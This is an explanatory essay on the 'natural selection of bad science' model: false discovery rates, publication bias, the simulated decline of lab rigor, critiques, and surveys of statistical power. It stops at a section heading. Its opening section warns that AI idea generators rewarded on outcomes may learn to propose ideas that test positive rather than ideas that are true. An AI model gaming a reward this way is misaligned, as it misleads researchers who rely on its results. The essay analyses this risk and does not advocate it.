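# The Natural Selection of Bad Science and AI Idea Generators Rewarded for Results

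## The claim and the statistics behind it

The natural selection of bad science is a hypothesis about why poor research methods persist. Methods spread when students carry their supervisor's habits into labs of their own and when researchers copy successful colleagues. If success mostly means publishing a lot, methods that yield more papers will spread faster. Careful work is slow and produces fewer publishable findings, so rigor can decline across a whole field even if nobody cheats or plans it. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) named the hypothesis and simulated a community of labs that never cheat but whose rigor still declines.

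The hypothesis bears on AI because developers have begun to train AI systems to generate research ideas and to reward them for how the ideas turn out. An idea generator is an AI system that proposes hypotheses or research projects, whether or not it also tests them. An outcome reward is a training signal based on what happened to an idea (a positive result, a score, a publication) rather than on a judgment of its promise. A careless test can give a false idea a positive result, and if the reward depends only on the result, the false idea will receive the same reward as a true one. So training might favor ideas that tend to come out positive over ideas that tend to be true. As with the labs, this could happen without anyone intending it.

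The idea generators are language models, programs that write text piece by piece, with numerical parameters that set how probable each next piece is. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many ideas, each idea gets a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that ideas like the high-scoring ones become more probable. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a setup in which the model reads the code for training another AI system and proposes an improvement in plain language. Software then turns the proposal into code and runs it, and the accuracy of the resulting system is the reward. An idea whose code fails to run gets a reward of zero. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the average reward rose under this kind of training, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement. Running every idea uses a lot of computing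 power, so in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) a second model predicts the gain from each proposal, and the reward is this prediction rather than a measured outcome.

### How many positive results are false

The statistics are based on a simplification in which every hypothesis is either true or false, and every investigation ends in either a positive result, which supports the hypothesis, or a null result, which does not. Either result can be wrong.

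The base rate, *b*, is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. It depends on the field and on how good researchers are at guessing what to test. *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015) considers values from below 1 in 10,000, for whole-genome scans, up to 1 in 2, for predicting the winner of a presidential election. The false positive rate, *α*, is the chance that a false hypothesis gets a positive result, and the detection rate, *W*, is the chance that a true hypothesis does.

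The detection rate covers everything a lab does between having an idea and announcing a result. It can easily be confused with statistical power, which is the chance that one particular statistical test detects a real effect of a given size, because Smaldino and McElreath call the detection rate "power" too, though they distinguish the two in a footnote. Statistical power depends heavily on sample size. In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2014) simulated 100,000 comparisons between two groups of 16 observations each, with a true difference of one standard deviation, and 78% of the tests detected it. A lab with few subjects, and so with low statistical power, can still have a high detection rate if it keeps trying new analyses until one works.

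But the same persistence also produces positive results for false hypotheses. A lab that declared every hypothesis supported would never miss a true one (*W* = 1) and would get a positive result for every false one (*α* = 1). Avoiding false positives takes rigor, which Smaldino and McElreath call effort, *e*, and more effort slows a lab's work.

What a reader of journals wants to know is the false discovery rate, the share of published positive results that are false. It follows from the other three quantities. A share *b* of the tested hypotheses is true, and a fraction *W* of those come out positive, which gives *bW*. A share 1 − *b* is false, and a fraction *α* of those come out positive as well, which gives (1 − *b*)*α*. Hence:

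FDR = (1 − *b*)*α* / [(1 − *b*)*α* + *bW*]

Colquhoun gives an example in which researchers test 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 10% work (*b* = 0.1), with *W* = 0.8 and *α* = 0.05, both common choices in planning a study. The tests give positive results for 80 of the 100 drugs that work and 45 of the 900 that don't, so 45 of the 125 positive results, or 36%, are false. The example assumes that each test is planned in advance and run without a flaw, so *W* is simply the statistical power. Sloppy research would add more false positives.

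Many people expect 5% of positive results to be false, because they confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery rate. Smaldino recalls in *Five Models of Science, Illustrating How Selection Shapes Methods* that when researchers asked students with scientific training a question of this kind, they most often answered that a positive result is 95% likely to be true. In Smaldino's own version of the problem, with *b* = 0.1, *α* = 0.05 and a detection rate of 0.5, a positive result is about 50% likely to be true.

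The formula rearranges one from Ioannidis (2005), *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, which uses the odds that a hypothesis is true. Ioannidis also added a term for bias, *u*, which is the share of analyses that should have given a null result but that researchers report as positive, perhaps after leaving out certain patients or looking at an unplanned subgroup. If *u* = 0.1 in the drug example, 82 of the working drugs get a positive result instead of 80, and about 130 of the useless ones do instead of 45. The researchers have 70% more positive results to publish, but nearly all of the extra ones are false, and the false discovery rate is 61%.

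Selection can act on differences in the share of tests that come out positive, which is *bW* + (1 − *b*)*α*. When true hypotheses are rare, the second term can grow far more than the first. At *b* = 0.1, raising *α* by one percentage point adds nine positive results per thousand tests, while raising *W* by one percentage point adds one.

Expected results per 1,000 tests:

| Base rate *b* | Detection rate *W* | False positive rate *α* | True positives | False positives | False discovery rate |
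|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 0.1, with bias *u* = 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.145 | 82 | 130.5 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 8 | 49.5 | 86% |

How bad the problem is in real science depends heavily on the base rate, *b*, which nobody has a good way to measure. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, called Colquhoun's value of 0.1 "wholly unrealistic", but admitted that they had no better idea of the true value than he did. Smaldino and McElreath, by contrast, think the base rate may be as high as 0.1 in some fields and is probably much lower in many others.

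Estimates from actual publications are rare. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* cites one by Jager and Leek, who extracted 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of medical journals and concluded that about 14% of the significant results may be false positives. Critics have found several limitations in their method. With *W* = 0.8 and *α* = 0.05, 14% would correspond to a base rate of about 0.28, so the 36% is best taken as an illustration. A higher base rate lowers the share of false positives, but the incentive remains, because a higher *α* still brings more positive results as long as some tested hypotheses are false.

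Statisticians also use the term "false discovery rate" when they correct for running many tests at once, and Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, conceded that borrowing it might have been a mistake.

### Publication bias

Publication bias, also called the file drawer problem, is the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null results. *Ending publication bias* (Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which fewer than 2 in 100 articles on prognostic markers, or on animal models of stroke, reported null findings. It also cites an analysis of 215 neuroscience journals, 180 of which did not explicitly welcome null studies. Editors are not the only cause, since reviewers treat null studies more harshly, other researchers cite them less, and many are never written up. Leaving a null result unwritten is sometimes reasonable,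 because a researcher who loses confidence in a line of work will often drop it before checking the null result as thoroughly as a positive one should be checked.

For a Registered Report, a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* compares results for the first hypothesis in 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary papers, all in psychology. The results were positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

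A 96% rate of positive results is hard to explain without some filtering of results or considerable flexibility in the analysis. Even if every hypothesis were true, labs with a detection rate of 0.8 would get positive results only 80% of the time. The researchers who made the comparison think that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain the lower rate in Registered Reports. The comparison alone can't confirm this, because researchers chose whether to use the format and may have used it for riskier hypotheses.

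Surveys of meta-analyses also suggest that the problem is worse in some social sciences than in biomedicine or physics. Curry and colleagues acknowledge critics who think the alarm has gone too far. Fanelli, for example, accepts that publication bias exists but warns against assuming it everywhere, because many fields have little evidence about it.

The false discovery formula covers only positive results, so publication bias against null results does not affect it. In the drug example, 45 of the 125 positive results are false whether or not the 875 null results are published. In their 2015 model, McElreath and Smaldino found that withholding null results on new hypotheses is often harmless or useful. When most new hypotheses are false, publishing every null result fills the literature with them and draws replication work toward ideas that have already failed once. The two suspected that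 their model exaggerates the benefit of withholding null results, since it ignores the effort labs waste repeating each other's unpublished failures.

Publication bias does change the incentives for labs. If only positive results become papers, and researchers need papers to advance their careers, a lab's future depends on how many positive results it gets.

### Selection without strategy

Natural selection requires variation, effects of that variation on survival or reproduction, and inheritance. Smaldino and McElreath argue that research methods meet all three conditions.

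Labs vary in how large their samples are, how they treat outliers and how many analyses they try. These differences affect careers, because habits that lead to publication help researchers win scarce positions, and hiring standards have been rising. Evolutionary biologists whom the French research agency CNRS hired in 2013 had 22 publications on average, against 12.5 for those it hired in 2005. Apprentices inherit research habits and statistical procedures by learning them from mentors and peers, and from successful people in their field whom they may never have met. They copy imperfectly, but selection requires only partial inheritance.

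Selection here means that the methods of successful labs spread, through copying or through the labs' students, whatever anyone intends. Smaldino and McElreath compare it to the evolution of the giraffe's neck. Giraffes that happened to have longer necks could reach more food and left more offspring, so the average neck grew over generations, but not because giraffes stretched. Similarly, the typical method in a field can change even if no researcher ever changes methods, as long as some researchers train more successors than others.

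Deliberate gaming differs from the natural selection of bad methods because it requires intent. To show how easily people could manipulate the *h*-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a researcher's work, one group wrote six fake papers under an invented name, filled them with citations to their own work and posted them on a university server. The group's Google Scholar scores rose sharply once Google had indexed the papers. A lab that honestly believes in small samples and flexible analysis isn't trying to manipulate anything, but if those habits bring it more papers, it will still leave more descendants than a more careful lab.

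Smaldino and McElreath suspect that real science contains some of both, but they acknowledge that the evidence cannot show how much of each. They observe that psychologists widely misunderstand statistical power and related ideas, and that nearly all the common misunderstandings make positive results more likely. Mistakes that would hurt a career are much less common. If the mistakes came only from confusion, we would expect both kinds to be common. Selection would explain the pattern, but so would wishful thinking by people who need to publish.

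Campbell's law covers both deliberate and unplanned distortion. The psychologist Donald Campbell held in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Some of his examples were plain abuse. In an experiment in Texarkana, contractors who gave children extra lessons earned money according to gains in test scores, and they taught the answers to items on the final test. Other examples involved no false numbers. When an employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

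McElreath and Smaldino's 2015 model, the forerunner of the 2016 simulation, tracks hypotheses, not the careers of labs. In each round a researcher either tests a new hypothesis or replicates a published one. The result is positive with probability *W* if the hypothesis is true and *α* if it is false, and it may or may not be published. Each hypothesis has a tally, its published positive results minus its published null results, and the model gives the probability that a hypothesis with a given tally is true. The base rate (*b*) and the false positive rate (*α*) mattered most. With *b* = 0.1, *W* = 0.8 and *α* = 0.05, most hypotheses with a tally of two were true. In a more pessimistic setting, with weaker methods and a low base rate, a tally of five or more was needed before most were true.

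Methods never change in McElreath and Smaldino's 2015 model, but near the end of the paper they worry that a research environment without replication may select for statistical practices that inflate false positives. Labs with such practices would publish more easily and place more students, "all while outrunning the truth". In their model from the following year, methods evolve.

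## How rewarding publications lowers rigor in the 2016 model

Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 labs. Each lab has a detection rate, *W*, and a level of effort, *e*, and keeps both for as long as it exists. The typical lab can therefore change only through selection. In the runs described here, labs test only new hypotheses. Effort still fell in versions where labs repeat published studies.

### One time step

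At each time step, every lab starts a study with probability

*h* = 1 − 0.2 · log10(*e*)

Effort runs from 1 to 100 and has no natural unit. A lab with *e* = 1 starts a study at every step, a lab with *e* = 10 at 80% of steps, and a lab with *e* = 100 at 60%. The most careful labs therefore start only 40% fewer studies than the least careful, which Smaldino and McElreath describe as a fairly conservative choice. They report that their results hold for any formula in which *h*, the chance of starting a study, falls as effort rises and never goes below zero. Because bad methods can also be laborious, they suggest "rigor" for readers who object to the word "effort".

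When a lab starts a study, it draws a hypothesis that is true with probability *b* = 0.1. All labs draw from the same pool, and none is better than the others at picking true hypotheses. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, compare this to reaching into a grab bag with closed eyes.

The lab then tests the hypothesis. Its false positive rate depends on both *W* and *e*:

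*α* = *W* / [1 + (1 − *W*)*e*]

Raising *W* also raises *α*, but a lab that puts in more effort, by collecting more data or planning its analyses in advance, can keep the same *W* with a lower *α*. At *e* = 75, a detection rate of 0.8 comes with a false positive rate of 0.05. The false positive rate rises steeply from there, to *α* = 0.20 at *W* = 0.95 and *α* = 0.57 at *W* = 0.99. At *W* = 1, *α* is also 1, as in a lab that declares every hypothesis supported. Smaldino and McElreath chose the formula for this general shape and did not fit it to data from real labs.

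A positive result becomes a paper and earns the lab one point. A null result earns nothing, and the lab never publishes it.

Once all labs have had their turn, one lab closes and a new one opens. The simulation draws ten labs at random and removes the oldest. It then draws another ten and copies the one with the most points. The new lab starts with no points and inherits its parent's *W* and *e*. If a run allows a trait to evolve, that trait has a 1% chance of changing slightly in the copy, typically by about 0.01 for *W* or 1 for *e*. Older labs have had more time to collect points, but a lab's age doesn't depend on its methods, so selection favors methods that earn points quickly.

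Copying the best of ten labs is strong selection. With 100 labs, about two thirds of new labs descend from one of the ten highest-scoring labs, and fewer than one in a thousand descend from the bottom half. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) used a similar rule in a later model, in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, and defended it as an unfortunate but realistic picture of much of academic science. They also tried a gentler rule, which made any lab's chance of becoming a parent proportional to its number of papers, and got slightly less dramatic but otherwise similar results.

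Smaldino and McElreath ran each simulation for a million steps and averaged 50 runs. Since one lab closes per step, a lab lasts about 100 steps on average, and the whole population turns over about 10,000 times per run. Nobody has matched these steps to years, so the model can show which way methods drift but not how fast a real field would change.

### When the detection rate can evolve

In one set of runs, every lab kept its effort at 75 while *W* evolved from a starting value of 0.8. Both *W* and *α* rose to 1, so every test came out positive and every study became a paper. The false discovery rate then equaled the share of hypotheses that were false, which was 90%.

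The outcome does not depend on the particular numbers. The chance that a study produces a paper is

*P* = *bW* + (1 − *b*)*W* / [1 + (1 − *W*)*e*]

Smaldino and McElreath note that differentiation shows *P* always rising with *W*. Written out, the derivative is

d*P*/d*W* = *b* + (1 − *b*)(1 + *e*) / [1 + (1 − *W*)*e*]²

Neither term can be negative, and their sum is positive for any base rate between 0 and 1. A higher *W* doesn't slow the lab down, since *h* depends only on effort. So at any value of *W*, a lab with a slightly higher *W* will publish more. At *e* = 75, raising *W* from 0.80 to 0.81, about the size of a typical mutation, produces 3% more papers, and roughly three quarters of the extra papers report false findings.

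Smaldino and McElreath call the case in which the detection rate, *W*, evolves unrealistic, because no research group could get away with methods that support every hypothesis and institutions can measure at least some parts of *W*, such as statistical power. They think it more plausible that institutions keep *W* reasonably high while effort declines, because peer reviewers struggle to spot false positives. Smaldino later called the runs in which *W* evolves "pretty unrealistic" and effort "notoriously difficult to assess".

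### When effort can evolve

In the other main set of runs, *W* stayed at 0.8 and effort was free to evolve from 75. Effort fell to 1, the lowest value Smaldino and McElreath allowed. At *e* = 1, the formula gives a false positive rate of *α* = 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67, the highest possible with this *W*.

The table compares labs at three levels of effort, with *W* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1. The 2016 paper gives the first two values of *h* and *α*, and the remaining figures are calculated from its equations.

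| Effort *e* | Studies per step *h* | False positive rate *α* | Papers per step | True findings per step | False findings per step | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.625 | 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.765 | 0.20 | 0.199 | 0.061 | 0.138 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.67 | 0.680 | 0.080 | 0.600 | 88% |

The top row has the same rates as Colquhoun's drug example, so the labs start from ordinary textbook standards. Over a typical lifetime of 100 steps, a lab at this starting level would publish about 8 papers, a lab with *e* = 15 about 20, and a lab with *e* = 1 about 68.

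The least careful lab in the table publishes 8.7 times as much as the most careful one. It runs 1.6 times as many studies, and each study is 5.4 times as likely to come out positive. Careless labs publish more mainly because nearly all their studies come out positive, and to a lesser extent because they work faster.

Either advantage alone would be enough to favor low effort. If journals published every null result, the least careful lab would still publish 1.6 times as much. If effort took no time, that lab would publish 5.4 times as much. Smaldino and McElreath likewise say their interpretation holds as long as null results are harder to publish or lower effort speeds up a lab's output. If neither condition held, all labs would publish equally and selection on effort would stop. But nothing would push effort back up, so it would drift randomly.

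The table also shows that true findings per step rise from 0.050 to 0.080 as effort falls, because a careless lab runs more studies without missing a larger share of the true hypotheses. But false findings multiply by 21 over the same range. The careful lab's papers contain roughly one false finding for every two true ones, while the careless lab's papers contain seven or eight false findings for every true one. A positive result from the careful lab raises the chance that a hypothesis is true from 10% to 64%, while one from the careless lab raises it to only 12%.

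The harm from lower rigor depends on how hard it is to tell true findings from false ones. If checking a claim took no effort, careless labs would be the better source of discoveries. No one checks findings in these runs, so false ones accumulate in the literature.

A lab with effort *e* = 74 publishes only 0.6% more than a lab with *e* = 75. That difference is too small to notice over a lifetime of about eight papers, where luck alone can easily add or subtract three. Selection can still act on it over thousands of generations, and the gain from lowering effort grows as effort falls. Going from *e* = 3 to *e* = 2 brings about 16% more papers. A field could therefore lose rigor for a long time before any lab had an obvious reason to think that carelessness increased its output.

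Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, reproduced these results by rebuilding the simulation in another programming language from the written description, without looking at the original code. The original authors joined only later, to discuss the results. In both main sets of runs, the final values came within 1% of the originals. The comparison also revealed a coding error in how labs chose between new hypotheses and replications, which did not affect runs without replication. In addition, the original program let a lab reproduce just before it closed, whereas the paper described the opposite order. Smaldino and McElreath (2023), in *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'*, acknowledged both problems and said the paper's conclusions still stood.

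### Objections about journals and rewards

Successfully rebuilding the model shows that its conclusions follow from its assumptions, but the assumptions can still be wrong. For example, the assumption that labs can publish every positive result looks doubtful. Real journals reject many papers, but the model has no peer review.

Smaldino replies that there is little evidence that reviewers can keep false discoveries out. Many published findings have failed to replicate, and several studies have found that reviewers of the same paper or grant proposal often disagree. In a later model, Smaldino and colleagues let journals publish some null results and let reviewers block some erroneous ones. Either change had to work almost perfectly to help much by itself. Moderate versions of both together reduced false discoveries in the literature because journals turned away the labs' worst work, but the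 labs' rigor barely improved. Smaldino adds that the reviewers would presumably be the same careless researchers.

The table suggests why better reviewing does so little to make labs more careful. Even if reviewers blocked every false finding, the careful lab would publish 0.050 papers per step and the least careful lab 0.080, so selection would still favor carelessness. The literature would contain only true findings, but its accuracy would depend entirely on the reviewers.

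Another objection is that false findings count exactly as much as true ones in these runs, whereas in real science a reputation for being right presumably has some value. A bonus for true findings would not be enough to reverse the result, though, because the least careful lab produces more true findings as well as more false ones. Reversing it would require a penalty for false findings. By the figures in the table, a penalty of only a tenth of the reward for a true finding would put the careful lab ahead, but someone would first have to find out which findings were false.

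Smaldino and McElreath accept that careers rarely depend only on the number of papers. The importance of the topic, the quality of the work and the respect of colleagues also matter, and many hiring committees try to judge quality. Smaldino and McElreath think this may be enough to keep standards high in some fields. They therefore conclude that rigor declines where success depends largely on output and nothing else counteracts that pressure, and they leave each field to judge how far this applies to it.

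The statistician Andrew Gelman welcomed the paper on his blog but doubted that researchers were after quantity. He wrote that just about anyone would prefer one paper in a top journal to five in lesser ones. Smaldino and McElreath had anticipated this point in the paper. They expected that adding journal prestige would change the model somewhat but leave its implications similar, since top journals favor surprising results, which are more likely to be false. They cite evidence that studies in prestigious journals have no more statistical power than others and that these journals retract more papers, although they admit that closer attention from readers probably explains part of the difference in retractions. Gelman similarly argued that the push for novelty and excitement can work directly against excellence.

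The model also gives every lab the same expected lifespan, but many real researchers leave academia early. Smaldino and McElreath argue that these departures only add noise if they are unrelated to publishing. If researchers leave because they have published too little, selection for output is stronger than in the model.

### Objections about how labs work

In the model, the detection rate doesn't depend on effort, although a lab that collects more data or measures more precisely should detect more true effects and report fewer false ones. Smaldino and McElreath admit that this departs from standard signal detection theory. They argue that researchers tend to reason as if their hypothesis were true, and so keep trying analyses until one works, however poor the data. For readers who picture labs fixing their procedures in advance, they call the separation of effort and detection a "narrative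 convenience".

Stewart and Plotkin make the opposite objection. They treat effort as caution, so a lab that puts in more effort misses more true effects. Adopting this assumption in the 2016 model would favor careless labs even more, all else being equal.

If effort instead helps labs detect true hypotheses, careless labs lose some of their true findings, but at a low base rate this barely reduces the number of papers they publish. Even a lab with *e* = 1 that never detected a true hypothesis, but still had a false positive rate of 0.67, would publish 0.60 papers per step. That is nearly eight times as many as the careful lab, though all of them would be false. The careful lab would publish more only if more than about 56% of the tested hypotheses were true. However, the claim that careless labs make more true discoveries could easily fail if poor data made true effects harder to find.

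The base rate deserves more attention, since Smaldino and McElreath ran the model only at *b* = 0.1 and say they did not do a full sensitivity analysis, though they published their code so that others could. With *b* = 0.5 and everything else as in the table, lowering *e* from 75 to 1 would multiply output by 2.8 instead of 8.7, and the false discovery rate would rise from 6% to 45%. Selection would still favor carelessness, but much more weakly. So in a field with good theory, the model predicts a milder effect than its headline result, even before considering that labs might put effort into choosing better hypotheses, as Stewart and Plotkin allow them to do.

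Stewart and Plotkin regard the model's end state, in which labs call every hypothesis true, as a pathology of the equations. When *W* reaches 1, the formula gives *α* = 1 for every level of effort, so even the most careful lab possible would support every false hypothesis. They think this should happen only when a lab makes no effort at all, and they changed the equations accordingly.

The criticism is fair, but it applies mainly to the runs in which *W* evolves, which Smaldino and McElreath call unrealistic. When effort evolves, *α* stops at 0.67, a somewhat arbitrary figure too, since it depends on the minimum they set for effort. If effort could fall to zero, *α* would equal *W*, and a positive result would carry no information. The model reaches these end points because nothing opposes the change. Smaldino and McElreath say as much about *W*, which they expect to rise until something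 stops it. They can defend the direction of change but not the end points, since a real field would presumably settle short of the extreme.

Gelman's more basic complaint was about the language of false positives. He dislikes it because real effects are rarely just present or absent. They vary in size and differ between people and situations. In the comments on his post, Smaldino and McElreath agreed that dividing hypotheses into true and false is unsatisfying. McElreath added that there can be many true and repeatable effects that teach us nothing important about what we want to understand. In *Bad science evolves*, an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Smaldino calls the division "overly simplistic but convenient". Gelman still thought that models with varying effects would lead to similar conclusions. In such a model, careless methods would presumably produce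 exaggerated effects as well as imaginary ones.

### Are researchers really producing more?

The model leaves out collaboration, which complicates the evidence. If rigor is falling as it does in the simulation, each lab's output should be rising. Publication lists have grown, as in the French hiring figures that Smaldino and McElreath cite, but a researcher can also get a longer list by sharing more papers with more people. If ten researchers each write one paper alone, each has one to list, but if they write the same ten papers in pairs, each has two.

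Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, tried to tell the two explanations apart in five fields in science, engineering and health. The main analysis counts the papers of about 90,000 researchers at Western institutions over the first ten years of their publishing careers. Between those who started in the late 1990s and those who started in the early 2010s, papers per researcher rose by 22% to 46%, depending on the field, and authors per paper rose by 39% to 62%. Leibel then divided the credit for each paper among its authors, giving the first author the largest share and the last author the second largest. By this measure, output changed by between −9% and +8%. The 8% increase, in chemistry and materials science, disappeared in other reasonable versions of the analysis, but the 9% decline in the life sciences remained.

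Leibel concludes that longer publication lists are not evidence that researchers are cutting corners to produce more. That seems right, and it weakens one reason to think the 2016 model is realistic. Smaldino and McElreath did mention that collaboration explained part of the growth in publications, and suggested that it may itself be a response to the pressure to publish, because contributing a little to many projects yields more papers than contributing a lot to a few. If so, researchers have found a way to lengthen their lists that the model doesn't include and that need not make any paper worse.

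The implications of stable output for the model's central claim are less clear. Stable output counts against a continuing decline in effort on the scale of the simulation, where output rises almost ninefold. But output would also be stable in a field whose rigor had fallen earlier and then stayed low. The amount of work in a paper can also change. Leibel cites an analysis which found that life-science papers from 2013 had more figures and much more supplementary material than papers from the early 1990s. If each paper now takes more work, researchers could be working more carefully while publishing at the same rate, or they could be spending the extra time on things that reviewers demand but that do little to prevent false positives, and counting papers can't show which is happening.

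The pattern may also differ elsewhere. Leibel mentions a study of leading US sociology departments in which publication rates rose even after allowing for collaboration. The five fields also do not include psychology, whose persistently low statistical power was one of the things the model was meant to explain.

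## Statistical power in the models and in the published record

In the 2016 paper's simulation, Smaldino and McElreath use "power" to mean the detection rate, *W*, which either climbs to 1 or stays at 0.8 while effort falls. The simulated labs have no sample sizes, and they do not evolve toward small studies with low statistical power. Readers can easily think they do, because just before presenting the simulation Smaldino and McElreath review how low statistical power is in published research and argue that small studies are cheap and easy to mine for significant results.

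In the simulation, a lab that makes up for small samples by trying one analysis after another would count as low in effort. But a small sample does not raise the false positive rate by itself. A lab that plans a single test and uses the usual 5% threshold has *α* = 0.05 whether it studies 20 people or 2,000, although it misses more true effects with the smaller sample. In Colquhoun's drug example, cutting *W* from 0.8 to 0.24 would reduce the true positives from 80 to 24 and leave the 45 false positives unchanged. The false discovery rate would rise from 36% to 65%, but the researchers would have only 69 positive results to publish instead of 125. So low statistical power reduces an honest lab's output, unless small studies save enough time and money for the lab to run many more of them.

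### When many small studies pay

Higginson and Munafò (2016), in *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions*, worked out when incentives favor underpowered studies. They model one scientist with a fixed budget, rather than a population of labs with inheritance. The scientist chooses how to split the budget between exploratory studies, which look for new effects, and confirmatory studies, which check published ones, and how many subjects to include in each exploratory study. Higginson and Munafò then search for the pair of choices that most helps the scientist's career.

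The number of exploratory papers is

*N*<sub>E</sub> = [*θT* / (*k* + 2*S*)] · (1 − *m*/*S*) · [*bW* + (1 − *b*)*α*]

The first factor is the number of exploratory studies the scientist can afford. *T* is the total budget, enough for 2,000 subjects, and *θ* is the share that goes to exploratory work. Each study has a setup cost *k*, equal to the cost of 20 subjects, plus the cost of its own subjects (2*S*, which suggests two groups of *S*). The second factor is the chance that a journal finds the sample large enough, with *m* = 3. The third is the share of tests that come out positive, since journals in the model publish exploratory studies only if the result is significant. Each study contains one test, so *W* here really is statistical power, and it rises with *S*. The false positive rate stays at 0.05. In the main example, the base rate is 0.2 and the typical true effect is a correlation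 of 0.21.

Confirmatory studies are large, and journals often publish them even when the result is null. The career value of all the papers together is

*V* = *γN*<sub>E</sub> + 1 − exp[−*φ*(*N*<sub>E</sub> + *N*<sub>C</sub>)]

where *N*<sub>C</sub> is the number of confirmatory papers that count. A high *γ* means a large bonus for novelty. A high *φ* means that each further paper soon adds little, as when a hiring panel looks only at a candidate's few best publications.

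The table shows the trade-off for a scientist who spends the whole budget on exploratory studies. The figures come from the formula for *N*<sub>E</sub>, assuming an ordinary comparison of two groups. The number of papers peaks at roughly 20 subjects per group, while 80% power requires 86.

| Subjects per group | Statistical power | Studies | Papers | True findings | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
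| 20 | 26% | 33 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 86 | 80% | 10 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The scientist who runs small studies publishes about 30% more papers but makes slightly fewer true discoveries. All of the extra papers are false positives. Every study has the same 4% chance of producing one, because 80% of hypotheses are false and 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out positive, and a scientist can run more studies when they are small. Higginson and Munafò calculate that the best sample size would be four times as large if false positives didn't help the scientist's career.

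In the full model, the best strategy is to spend most of the budget on exploratory studies with 10% to 40% power, depending on the parameters. About half of the resulting papers reach wrong conclusions. With the values of *γ* and *φ* that Higginson and Munafò take to represent current incentives, the best power is around 15%. Lowering both values makes confirmatory work worthwhile but raises the best power only to about 20%.

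The result depends heavily on how lenient journals are and on how much subjects cost relative to setting up a study. With *m* = 3, a study with 20 subjects per group still has an 85% chance of passing the journal's check on sample size. Power rises when journals are stricter, although very strict journals leave almost no novel research. If setting up a study costs as much as 100 subjects instead of 20, the calculation used for the table gives a best sample of about 60 per group and power of about 65%. So when subjects become cheap relative to the rest of a study, even a scientist who cares only about publishing should use larger samples.

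Higginson and Munafò consider their results conservative because the scientist in their model never tries several analyses until one works. A real scientist could run small studies and also analyze each one flexibly, which would combine the low statistical power in that model with the high false positive rate in the 2016 simulation.

They describe scientists as adapting to incentives "consciously or unconsciously", and the mathematical optimum is the same whether a scientist works it out or inherits it from a successful supervisor. Low power in real studies therefore can't show which process produced it.

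### Five decades of power surveys

To review real studies, Smaldino and McElreath started with two earlier reviews that together covered 25 surveys of statistical power in psychology and the social sciences from 1960 to 1984. They then searched Google Scholar for later surveys citing either review and found 19 more. Each of the 44 surveys estimates how often the studies in a set of journals would detect a small effect (a difference between groups of 0.2 standard deviations) at the 5% significance threshold. The average power was 0.24, so a typical study would miss a small effect about three times out of four. The surveys run to 2011, and their year explained almost none of the variation in power (*R*² = 0.00097).

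An average power of 0.24 corresponds to roughly 80 people in each of two groups, whereas 80% power would take nearly 400. Since every survey uses the same effect size and threshold, the average mostly reflects sample size, and the flat trend means that samples hardly grew. Many of the effects researchers look for are larger, so the average does not imply that three quarters of true effects went undetected. *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* (Vankelecom, Schacht and colleagues, 2025) cites a different kind of estimate, which Stanley, Carter and Doucouliagos derived from 200 meta-analyses in psychology. They found that median power was about 36% and that only 8% of studies had adequate power.

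Smaldino and McElreath admit that their data are far from complete for any field. They also suspect that the surveys overestimate power, because the surveys cover only published studies, which usually needed a significant result to be published. Their search may have introduced the opposite bias, because people who cite a famous paper about low power probably have a reason to expect low power in the journals they survey. The surveys also cover different fields, so averaging them could hide an improvement in one field. Comparisons within a single journal avoid this problem, but they are rare. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) cites one by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, who found that median power for medium-sized effects was 0.46 in 1960 and 0.37 in 1984.

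The simulation predicts that rigor will decline until something stops it, but the surveys mostly show stagnation in statistical power. Smaldino and McElreath argue that the stagnation itself needs explaining, because the psychologist Jacob Cohen published a widely cited warning about low power in 1962 and many others repeated it. Perhaps selection for small studies canceled out the warnings, or perhaps there was little selection and the warnings had no effect.

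Cost and misunderstanding could each explain much of the low power in published studies. Large samples are expensive when each subject needs a brain scan or years of follow-up. Vankelecom and colleagues report that Vankov, Bowers and Munafò asked the researchers who wrote 183 articles in a leading psychology journal in 2012 how they had chosen their sample sizes. Of the 94 who replied, fewer than one in ten had used a formal power calculation. Many researchers seem to have followed custom rather than worked out what would serve their careers.

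That is evidence against widespread calculation, but not against selection, which acts on customs. The alternative to selection is that students copy the use of small samples from successful and unsuccessful supervisors alike, in which case the custom could persist for decades without helping anyone's career.

### Has practice improved since?

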